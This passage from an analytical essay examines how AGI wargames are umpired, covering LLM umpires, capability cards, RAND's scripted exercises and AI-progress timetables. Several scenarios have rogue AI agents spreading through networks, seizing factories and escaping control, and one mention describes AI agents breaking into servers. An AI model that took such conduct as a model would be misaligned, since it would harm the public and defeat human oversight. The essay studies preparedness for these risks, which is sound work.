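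So overruling an umpire can be reasonable. Bringing *Kaga* back is harder to defend, because it let the planners rehearse the next operation without the loss they had just suffered. In an AGI game, a sponsor who dislikes a ruling could restore the leader's cluster before the next turn. The designer should at least record both rulings and the reasons for them. Historians could compare Ugaki's ruling with the actual battle, but designers of AGI games have no such event to compare their rulings with.

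### Language models as umpires

Some designers have tried giving the expert's job to a language model, an AI that produces text in reply to written instructions. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced an early system called Snow Globe. Hogan and Brennen worked at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, an investor that works with American intelligence agencies.

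In Snow Globe, a language model acts as the "control", or umpire, and people or other models can act as players. The system keeps a written history of the game. In each turn, the players state their plans. The control receives the history, the plans and the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month", and the narrative it writes is the ruling.

The control writes an outcome without estimating the chance that a plan will work. If it received the order to attack the cluster, it would write a paragraph in which training either stopped or continued. The software adds randomness to the text, so another run could end differently. A designer would have to repeat the turn many times to estimate the odds.

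Hogan and Brennen also wanted developments that no player had ordered, such as riots or terrorism. They found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction was enough. In their sample game between two fictional countries, several leaders of a breakaway province defected to the other side. Surprises like this make a game livelier, but an umpire that is always told to include them may produce more than would occur in the real world.

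The control's most common faults were repeating itself from turn to turn and departing from players' plans, usually by inventing new ones. Departing from plans could be serious in a game about AGI. If the leader asked only for an investigation of the outage, an umpire that added a retaliatory strike would take the most important decision away from the player.

To test the system, Hogan and Brennen had models play the leaders of the two countries and gave them "dove" or "hawk" personalities. They ran each combination 20 times, with a single turn of one year:

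| Leaders | Games with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| A dove and a hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but the jump to 14 probably isn't. The jump shows that the players' personalities affected the story. This was a fairly easy test, however, because the doves were told to avoid war at all costs, while the hawks were allowed to start one. The result doesn't show that the control's rulings were realistic, and Hogan and Brennen warn against relying on the raw probabilities.

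The CIA later used Snow Globe with its own staff. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a game held in April 2025 with six human players. The models mainly served as the players' assistants. The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and everyone who answered the survey said their assistant seemed accurate. These results suggest that people liked the assistants, but they aren't evidence that a model can umpire.

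During the preparations, a small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when that didn't suit the character it was playing. A larger model, GPT-3.5, did this less. If a model acting as umpire had the same tendency, players might mistake its bias for evidence that crises over AI usually end in talks. Brennan and colleagues also defend language models' tendency to make things up, calling it "hallucination with purpose", because an umpire has to invent results that nobody planned. An invented riot does little harm in a training game, but players may come away believing an invented fact about what AGI can do.

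The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a three-phase trial of AI models on a game with stricter rules, held in Norway on 28 November 2025. When AI ran the whole wargame alone, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. When it helped human players, it explained the rules well but carried them out less accurately. The staff then rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them significantly better. The centre published no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The result fits Epstein's finding that AI judges contradicted themselves less when they started from the rulebook's number, though both results depend on someone having written good rules first.

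*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes in more detail what models get wrong. It reports on a November 2025 wargame at George Mason University's National Security Institute, in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries but didn't umpire the game. A human game master checked the model's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

Reviewers found that the model played Russia coherently and was good at applying pressure without starting a war. They also found it too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and its operations ran without the delays, corruption and poor communication that hamper real ones. Wolfe blames this partly on the instructions, which penalised escalation, and partly on the model's training. A model with the same tendencies would be a poor umpire for the cluster attack, because it might let a complicated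 operation go exactly to plan.

Factual mistakes got past the game master as well. The model justified a "scientific safety zone" with a 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. People could catch these errors because the facts can be looked up, but if a model ruled that an AGI could get into an isolated network in four days, nobody at the table could look up whether that was right.

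### Does a model know more about AGI than a person?

A language model was trained on far more text than any facilitator has read, probably including both of the 2025 forecasts, but the people who wrote that text hadn't seen an AGI either. When a model gives the cluster attack a 40% chance, it is in effect combining the views of an unknown number of experts, bloggers and novelists, with unknown weights. The designer therefore knows less about the sources of that estimate than if they had pooled the views of three named experts.

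An AI model's opinion about a stronger successor is not a test of that successor, even though the model is an AI itself. A designer could learn more by giving the model a practice network and measuring how far it gets, though someone would still have to judge how much better the next system will be. Using a model as umpire could also create a conflict of interest, because AI companies are often among the players in these games and one of them may have trained the model.

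A model can repeat rulings more easily than a human facilitator, who gets tired, forgets earlier turns and changes their mind over four years of games. It can rule on the same attack 50 times in an afternoon, and the designer can then change one assumption and run it all again. Its rulings will still vary between runs, though they vary less, as in Epstein's study, if it starts from a number that someone has already set. So a model is likely to be more useful for applying an expert's assumptions than for supplying its own, and the expert has to write those assumptions down before the game.

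## How do technology trees and capability cards define an AI's powers?

A designer can record an expert's assumptions on a capability card, a written statement of what a future system can do, what it requires and what effect it has in the game. A technology tree sets the order in which players can earn the cards. When a player uses a system, the umpire reads the card instead of working out again what the AI could do.

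Here is an invented card for an AI cyber system that the laggard could use against the leader's training cluster. The umpire rolls six-sided dice for the attack, and each 5 or 6 is a success.

| Entry | Automated intrusion system |
|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Level 2 research on autonomous agents, then a successful development project |
| What it does | Finds unknown flaws in software and writes code to exploit them, about as well as ten expert hackers, in days instead of months |
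| Limits | Needs human operators to choose targets; can mount one major operation per turn |
| Effect on the game's numbers | Adds two dice to a cyberattack; a successful attack on a training cluster takes two research dice from its owner for the next turn |
| Who knows about it | Only the owner, until the first attack; the victim then identifies the attacker on a roll of 5 or 6 |
| Counter | Cutting the cluster's controls off from outside networks raises the number of successes needed from two to three |

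Each entry settles something that players would otherwise argue about. The prerequisite prevents the laggard from claiming the system on turn one. The comparison with ten expert hackers is more useful than the phrase "superhuman hacking" because an umpire can picture what ten good hackers might do to a guarded network. The limits prevent the laggard from attacking the cluster, the power grid and a bank in the same turn. The umpire uses the last two entries to decide whether the leader can blame anyone and what the leader could have done to protect itself.

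The effect on the game's numbers is probably the hardest entry to write. If each turn covers two years, as in Intelligence Rising, a three-month outage is over long before the next turn. The designer has to convert the outage into something the game counts, such as research dice, and guess whether it should equal one die or two.

### NATO's cards for future weapons

NATO used cards like these for future weapons years before anyone played Intelligence Rising. In its Disruptive Technology Assessment Game, scientists and officers judged ideas for military systems that didn't exist yet. In *Michel Rademaker will lead a Disruptive Technology Assessment Game in Madrid*, HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, announced a four-day game with four scenarios and people from eight NATO and partner countries.

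Canada's defence research agency ran its own version in Ottawa in October 2010. In two days, 24 participants wrote 47 "Idea of Systems" cards (Adlakha-Hutcheon, Hazen and colleagues, 2012, *2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part 1 Report and Analysis*). A card was usually a one-page description of something armed forces might have between 2020 and 2030.

Two teams of scientists, each with a military adviser, wrote cards to solve five problems set in the Horn of Africa. The teams then faced a Red team of officers, who looked for ways to defeat each system while referees allowed or disallowed moves. One card proposed sedating everyone in a convoy so that soldiers could rescue a hostage. The Red team replied with a device that would kill the hostage if the soldiers used their weapon.

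Another problem, similar to the cluster example, was how to defend military networks against hackers. One team proposed a network with an AI "immune system" against computer viruses. The Red team's cards for the same problem included a physical attack on the network and viruses inserted during production. A scientist working alone on the card might have thought only of attacks that arrive over the network.

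The organisers planned a second part for early 2011, which would measure a card's importance without dice. Teams of officers would plan a mission, receive the cards and then revise their plans, and the cards that changed the plans most would be judged the most disruptive. A designer of an AGI game could do the same by asking the laggard for its plans before and after it receives the intrusion system. If the laggard was already going to attack the cluster, the card affects the attack's odds of success but doesn't change the decision to attack.

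Participants had mixed opinions of the first part. Of the 26 who returned feedback forms, nine said it had helped them develop systems from the chosen technologies, seven said it hadn't, and six said maybe. Some wanted more time. Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues recommended adding a session for both sides to improve the cards together, so that teams would focus less on beating each other.

### The first rules of Intelligence Rising

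Avin and colleagues used a device similar to the one in NATO's game, which they don't cite, when they gave Intelligence Rising its first rules in 2019. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin developed the game, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the rules made games more consistent, let more kinds of people take part fully and reduced the expertise facilitators needed.

Eight players formed four teams representing the governments of the United States and China and the companies Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chose two policy actions and assigned its research talent. A policy action could be almost anything, so the limit of two forced a government to choose between, say, dealing with unemployment and protecting its laboratories. Teams committed to their choices without knowing those of the others.

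Each team had a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power. The facilitator used these numbers to rule on policy actions, which could then change the numbers. A "world chaos" score measured global instability. It covered harms from AI, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change.

The technology tree was a chart that players worked through from left to right. They had to make progress on earlier technologies before pursuing later ones. They could also spend talent on turning a technology into products and capabilities. Each product or capability had a card listing the technology it required and its effect on the game's numbers. The facilitator rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project.

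As players unlocked more technologies, the number of projects to choose from could overwhelm them. Avin and colleagues saw players pick at random, settle quickly for something good enough, or head for one distant technology. The researchers attributed this partly to the rules, but thought real decision-makers might have the same difficulty if AI research speeds up. A more detailed tree could therefore represent technology more realistically but make players' decisions less thoughtful.

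### Two lanes, four levels

The online version, which the team began testing in April 2020, simplified the tree to two lanes. One lane covers AI that handles language and models the world. The other covers AI that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in increasingly complex environments.

At level four, research can lead to either of two systems that Gruetzemacher and colleagues call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One is AGI, which the game defines as an agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised AI services that together can do what an AGI could. Because the game defines these terms, the umpire doesn't have to argue about what "AGI" means. But a game normally ends soon after a team builds either system, so the cards mainly define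 what AI can do before then.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, includes three cards from the first level of the language lane:

| Card | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| General Language Model | Paper | +1 talent |
| Prompt Continuation | Product | +1 budget |
| Automated Propaganda | Capability | +1 soft power |

These cards are much shorter than the invented card for the intrusion system. The Automated Propaganda card lists a prerequisite and an effect but no limits or counter, so the facilitator has to decide what the capability can't do and how a rival could resist it.

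The size of the effect matters because a team can win by keeping its budget, or its score for one kind of power, three points above the next highest for a full turn. The other way to win is to safely develop AGI or CAIS. If two teams are level on soft power, one of them needs three cards like Automated Propaganda to take a winning lead, but it would need only two if the designers had made the effect +2. Nobody has measured how many points AI propaganda is worth, so the designers' guess determines how close the card brings a team to winning.

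Global stability starts at 7 out of 10, and everyone loses if it falls to zero. The designers also wrote a set of "concerns", which are harmful consequences of particular AI applications. Players can use their actions to reduce a concern, but stability falls if they ignore the concern.

Everyone also loses if a team develops AGI or CAIS without sufficient safety measures. When several teams finish on the same turn, each rolls separately for safety, and a single unsafe system makes everyone lose. If each team has an 80% chance of building a safe system, the chance that all the systems are safe is 64% with two teams and 51% with three.

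### Working out the dice

According to the slides, the game master resolves actions with several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 is a success. The slides don't give the number of successes a research project needs, and that number greatly affects the project's chances. Each die has a two in three chance of failing, so five dice produce at least one success 87% of the time. The table compares a project's chances when it needs one success and when it needs two.

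| Dice | One success needed | Two successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |

If a project needs only one success, a team with five talent can get more advances by splitting them across projects. Five projects with one die each produce 1.7 successes on average, while a single project with five dice can produce only one advance and fails 13% of the time. Concentrating makes sense if the team urgently needs one particular technology. If a project needs two successes, one die can't complete it, so the team has to concentrate.

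Having more talent than a rival helps under either rule, especially since the levels come in order. If a team attempts one level per turn and needs one success each time, it has a 57% chance of climbing four levels in four turns with five talent, but only about a 10% chance with two. The General Language Model card also adds one talent, so early success makes later success more likely.

The designers meant to explore this effect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that in 2019 they could see top researchers gathering at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, and attracting others. A team can lose talent too. In the online game where China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, Alphabet was left with a single talent for its attempt at AGI, and the attempt failed.

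Suppose the laggard wants to attack the leader's training cluster with the intrusion system. The umpire rolls one die for each of the laggard's two points of cyber power, plus two for the card. The attack needs two successes, so it has a 41% chance of working, compared with 11% without the card. If the leader has disconnected the cluster's controls from outside networks, the attack needs three successes and the chance falls back to 11%.

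The laggard also has to earn the card, which takes one turn of research and one of development. Suppose each needs one success. If the laggard puts three talent on the project each turn, it has a 50% chance of getting the card in two turns and a 20% chance of getting it and then disabling the cluster on the third. With one talent each turn, those chances are 11% and 5%. Concentrating its talent makes the laggard more than four times as likely to succeed in three turns, but it gives up other research.

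A successful attack takes two of the leader's five research dice for a turn. If the leader's next project needs one success, its chance falls from 87% to 70%. If the project needs two, its chance falls from 54% to 26%. A laggard might reasonably decide that the attack is worth the risk of war in the second case but not in the first. An observer who didn't know the rule could easily attribute that difference to the players.

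### Testing the cards against what happened

The main advantage of cards is consistency. The intrusion system adds the same two dice on turn two and turn six, no matter who owns it or how well they argue. Cards are also easy to inspect, because anyone who thinks two dice are too many can see the number and work out the effect of using one instead.

But the deck covers only what its writers thought of. The Canadian cards were about the 2020s, so we can compare them with what happened. The organisers chose seven areas of technology, including quantum devices, very small satellites, virtual reality and internet-based social networking, but not AI. Although AI did appear in the idea for defending a network, a game that relied on these cards would have given it a minor part in the decade when it became a major concern of governments.

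The tree in Intelligence Rising has done better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a "surprisingly reasonable approximation" of AI progress up to 2024. The sample cards partly support this, since general language models did arrive early and companies did sell products that continue a user's prompt. The designers hadn't specifically predicted ChatGPT's sudden popularity, but they had included a boom in AI products. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues are judging their own tree, and they don't compare it with events card by card. The General Language Model card is also hard to get wrong, because it fits both a weak model from 2019 and a far stronger one from 2026.

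The game was less accurate about who would make the advances. It concentrated on large companies and included start-ups only as outside shocks, but start-ups such as OpenAI built many of the leading systems. The designers included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. They also struggled to represent companies that release their models openly, such as Mistral and Meta. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* describes a later game with companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek as teams.

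The game's measure of research resources also became outdated. "Talent" combined researchers, data and computing power. As leading companies competed for chips, computing power became important enough that the designers added separate rules for it at a player's request. Without those rules, wrecking a training cluster could have the same effect as hiring away a few researchers, the loss of some dice.

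The order of discovery is harder to fix. The online tree puts language and reinforcement learning in separate lanes, but developers have since combined them by using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, write code and operate computers. The tree also makes players develop products and capabilities one at a time, but GPT-4 could write propaganda, write code and play a rogue AGI in a matrix game without a separate research project for each.

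Other events are hard to represent with cards even if the designers foresaw the technology. Intelligence Rising has cards for finding software flaws automatically and for autonomous cyber weapons, and a team that develops one of these capabilities then decides whether to use it. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI hadn't decided to attack anyone. A facilitator could introduce a similar accident, but that would depart from the idea that players control the systems on their cards.

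### How the designers keep the game open

The designers did not intend the cards to cover everything. Policy actions remained free-form, and Avin and colleagues found that some players were happy to work around the research rules by proposing new products or founding new organisations. The facilitator can also announce that someone outside the four teams has made a breakthrough. These options allow surprises, but the facilitator has to rule on them without a card.

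In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to reflect growing research on how to govern advanced AI. A chart of policies could help players in government teams, who had often struggled to think of inventive regulations. If the chart lists each policy's effects, it could also make facilitators' rulings on those policies more consistent. But it could have the same weakness as the technology tree, because a policy that nobody had proposed by 2023 wouldn't be on it. There is little evidence yet on how well the policy tree works, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games that used it from their study.

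Updating the cards also makes games harder to compare. The core rules and materials of the online version stayed largely the same over the 43 games in that study, while AI changed enormously. This made the games easier to compare, but later players were using a deck that was becoming outdated. If the designers had rewritten the cards every year, the games would have been more current, but a change in how the games ended could have come from the new cards instead of the players. A designer who wants current cards and comparable games could replay some games with the old deck after each update.

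## What can a game show when the AI's powers are written into the script?

The simplest way to keep games comparable is to stop players from changing what happens. In a scripted exercise, the organisers write the whole crisis beforehand, including what the AI has done and how much damage it has caused. Players discuss the crisis and recommend a response, then receive the next part of the script, which is the same whatever they recommended.

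When the script fixes what the AI can do, an umpire has very little to decide. Suppose the leader's training cluster fails in the first turn, and in the second the players learn that the laggard's AI caused the failure and that repairs will take nine months. A group that spent the first turn cutting the cluster's controls off from outside networks would get the same second turn as a group that only drafted a diplomatic protest. Strictly speaking, this is hardly a wargame, because the players' choices don't affect what happens next.

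Scripts save the organisers a lot of writing. If players could choose among four responses, and each could succeed or fail, the organisers would need to write eight versions of the second turn and 64 of the third. Ten groups spread over eight versions would also rarely face the same crisis.

Scripts also reduce the number of runs needed to study how people respond to an attack. If an umpire gave the laggard's attack a 40% chance of success, only about four groups in ten would have to respond to a disabled cluster, whereas all ten would if the script made the attack succeed. The designer learns more about how people respond to a successful attack, but nothing about whether the attack would succeed.

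### How RAND runs a Day After exercise

In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 AGI exercises in this format over the past year, which used nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that is 13 or 14 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of exercises at "hundreds".

The method is older than the interest in AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes exercises from the 1990s in which security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an imaginary information-warfare crisis during a regional conflict.

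The AGI version has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. In the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, the players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players represent their departments' interests but don't have to imitate real officials.

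In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of the government's goals, its options and their possible consequences. The players have a list of possible actions from their fictional staffs, and they agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the expert returns with news that usually makes the crisis worse but sometimes just takes it in an unexpected direction. The players discuss it in the same way, then revisit their first recommendations. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

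Experts still have to make some rulings in this format. If a player asks whether the hostile AI can reach computers with no outside connection, the expert's answer could affect which options the group takes seriously. Two experts using the same script might answer differently.

The game is normally set 12 to 18 months ahead. Unless the script changes them, politics, foreign relations and technology are much as they are today, so officials can use what they already know about their own departments. But this assumption favours the attacker, because the script can introduce a much more capable AI while leaving the country's computer systems about as vulnerable as they are now. In reality, defenders would probably have some of the same AI and might have used it to fix some of the weaknesses.

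### The Robot Insurgency scenario

Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It was set in late 2025 or early 2026, which was sooner than usual.

The cyberattack in the first turn has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power supplies. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The players have to consider who carried out the attack, how to respond, and how to prevent another.

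A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible, have spread through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Fifty people took part, about two thirds of them analysts:

| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
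| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The officials included former deputy secretaries. RAND invited people from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the intelligence agencies. It looked first for people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added others who had shown interest in it or whom invitees recommended. These people could discuss the crisis sensibly without preparation, but they may have been more willing than most officials to accept its premise.

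The players' responses to different culprits conflicted most clearly over China. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to discourage further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

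Every group wanted better ways to trace an attack, which isn't surprising, because the writers hid the attacker's identity and then asked the players to discuss it. The players' views on China are more informative, because the script didn't require them. In all four runs, players said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital against a rogue AI. The third group consisted almost entirely of analysts and the fourth entirely of current and former officials, so this view doesn't seem to depend on one kind of player.

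Players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Every group wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but doubted that the government could do so on a large scale. Many of these systems belong to private companies, and some come from abroad.

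In two runs, players discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The players did not settle the question in either run. A scripted exercise is useful here because it reveals a disagreement that officials could work through before a crisis.

### Other scripts, other assumptions

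The other scenarios give AI different powers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says its system has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for help.

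Across six runs, the players' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought so were more willing to speed up American development or obstruct China's, even at some risk to stability between the two countries. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

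This script leaves the AI's powers partly open, because the company only claims to have AGI. Players had to judge whether the claim was true, and Predd and colleagues found that the players' sense of how much time was left depended on how they defined AGI. So players can question a capability in a scripted game, but nothing that happens later shows who was right.

The Viral Uplift scenario assumes that AI can design a dangerous virus. Someone releases the virus by accident, it causes a pandemic, and governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The participants disagreed about whether AI had changed biological threats fundamentally or only made existing ones worse. Their highest priority was better outbreak monitoring and earlier warning.

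Like Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise is about losing control of AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* combines Cyber Surprise with four other scenarios and covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. Its main result therefore comes from all five scenarios together. It is a list of the plans and abilities that players thought governments would need if technical control, the economy and public trust were all at risk of collapse.

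Even a script with a definite culprit can leave players unsure whom to blame. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which the script made China responsible for a campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI and job losses, and later for physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to act, because protest, foreign influence and sabotage were hard to tell apart.

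### What the script can't test

None of these exercises can show whether a response would have worked. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. The exercise ended before anyone could find out how such a weapon would affect the agents or nearby hospitals.

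The second turn can even mislead players about the first. Suppose a group recommends a rapid shutdown of infected systems and then hears that the agents have spread worldwide. When the facilitator asks the players to look back at their advice, they may conclude that shutdowns don't work, even though the writers chose that outcome before the group said anything. A group that recommended no shutdown would have heard the same news.

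*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a script in which this could easily happen. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose government had backed a fictional AI model, FlowGPT. Criminals were using it for cyberattacks, but the government had some influence over its developer. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model appeared with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. A cabinet that had negotiated strict limits on FlowGPT lost most of the benefit, however good its agreement was.

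The game's writers chose a second turn in which restrictions on developers failed, so the players' concern about open-weight models doesn't show that such restrictions usually fail. That development is still plausible, and officials should probably prepare for it.

Deals are equally hard to test. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, but they were all playing American officials, so nobody could refuse the offer, demand something in return or use the talks to gain time. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate RAND game for relations between states.

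A scripted game also doesn't test its assumption about what AI can do. Many players in Robot Insurgency thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents. Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the agents had spread, which the scenario's writers had decided. If the agents had reached only three data centres, the players might have thought cutting the power was enough. They would then have had less reason to ask for backups of the financial, food and health systems.

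Repeating the exercise provides no evidence about whether AI agents could do what the script says. If an expert gives them a 10% chance of being able to take over factories by a certain date, the expert should still say 10% after 100 runs of a script in which they do, even though those runs provide a great deal of information about the players.

### What repetition is good for

RAND defends the format by saying that its goal is, in Girven's words, "not prediction but preparedness". For each exercise, Smith and colleagues ask which issues players had to make up their minds about, which capabilities they wished the government had, and which plans it should already have written. They expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to legislate for them all in advance.

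A good argument for scripts is that they can expose gaps in preparation, just as a fire drill can reveal a locked exit, even though neither shows how likely the emergency is. Robot Insurgency could show that officials have no list of the systems they would need to unplug first, a list they would also want in many other emergencies. The date in the script has passed without such an attack, but the missing list is still a problem.

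The findings are more convincing when they recur under different assumptions. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted the government to be able to analyse AI systems quickly, and those in Two Moonshots wanted it to be able to check claims about AGI. The European officials wanted independent experts so they wouldn't have to rely on FlowGPT's developer. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* makes a similar recommendation after games about job losses and powerful AI companies.

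These four crises involve quite different assumptions about AI, so the need for independent testing probably doesn't depend on any single one. The exercises are still weaker evidence than four separate studies would be, because RAND helped run all of them and its usual method is to ask players what the government lacks.

RAND had planned to compare results across scenarios and has begun to publish these comparisons. In the economic games, notetakers recorded every discussion on a standard template. An internal RAND AI tool then combined the findings, and RAND reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness. The economic and loss-of-control reports each cover 26 games, but both include the Business and Civil Society scenario, so some games may be counted in both totals.

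Scripts can also change between runs. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its list of possible actions to sharpen the discussion. This was sensible for a new exercise, but a difference between the first group and the fourth could come from the changes as well as the players.

They also hope that enough runs of one scenario will let them judge which policies would be best, but the exercises can't show that on their own. If 90 groups out of 100 recommend a shutdown, RAND will know that people like its players favor one. It will still need engineers to find out whether a shutdown would stop the agents.

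Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in later runs a way to trace the attack quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, to see how much these help. That would test more directly what officials need, but the game's writers would have to decide how well the new tool works. Players would value a tool that always names the attacker within an hour much more than one that takes a month and is wrong three times in ten.

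## How do designers decide how fast the AI improves?

A script like Robot Insurgency needs only one version of the AI because its story lasts about a week. In a game that covers several years, the AI has to get better between turns, and designers have three kinds of rule for deciding by how much:

| Rule | What players can influence | What they can't influence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | How they use each new system and prepare for the next | When it arrives |
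| Players' investment | Who gets a system, and when | How much progress each unit of investment buys |
| Random draw | How well prepared they are if a system comes early or late | The draw |

The rule affects which strategies are worth trying. If a player moves half their researchers from building AI to making it safe, their next system arrives later under an investment rule, but under a strict timetable they get the extra safety with no delay.

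### A timetable from *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, uses that forecast as the timetable for AI progress in its tabletop exercise. It has run the four-hour exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players each time.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who played the AI in one run of the game, writes that the AI improves at the pace *AI 2027* predicts and that each 30-minute round covers a few months. Play begins in April 2027 of that forecast, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

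The project starts there because it considers April 2027 the last point in its scenario that is close to a robust prediction. It expects governments to consider extreme moves only after that date, but starting that late leaves players little time to bargain. Players can still interrupt the timetable. In one variant, an American-led agreement paused AI development, and the facilitator had to judge what the pause achieved.

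More than a dozen earlier exercises, with hundreds of participants, informed the forecast *AI 2027*, which now sets the pace for new exercises. Most runs end with superintelligence, but this doesn't support the forecast, because its timetable produced that result. This circularity is probably worse for the forecast's political predictions than for its technical ones, because the project researched the pace of AI progress separately and received independent estimates from the forecasting company FutureSearch.

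The forecasters have compared their timetable with real events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the forecast pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and how they were combined. Kokotajlo used 75% as his main figure and also considered 60%.

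A slower clock would give players more turns. There are nine months between the start of April 2027 and the end of the year, when *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving. If each round covers three months, the number of turns changes as follows:

| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Months to superintelligence | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 12 | 4 |
| 60% | 15 | 5 |

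Suppose the laggard needs two turns to develop a system for breaking into networks, and attacks the leader's training cluster on the third. If the AI improves at full pace, the game ends before the leader can respond. At 60% of that pace, the leader has two more turns to retaliate, rebuild or negotiate, even if the players are just as aggressive.

The February grading also included a slower estimate, which accounted for slower growth in computing power and research staff. In that estimate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Covering those two years in three-month rounds would take eight rounds, which would fill all four hours and leave no time for a briefing or debriefing.

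More recent evidence suggests faster improvement. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check this properly.

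Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development, but the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Forecasters' expectations have changed a lot within a year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. If designers changed the clock after every update, runs would be hard to compare. They would do better to choose two clocks, such as 60% and 100%, and run several groups on each.

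### Letting players pay for progress

In Intelligence Rising, teams spend talent to get research dice, so they can slow AI progress by spending talent on other things. Players can't do this in games where AI improves on a strict timetable.

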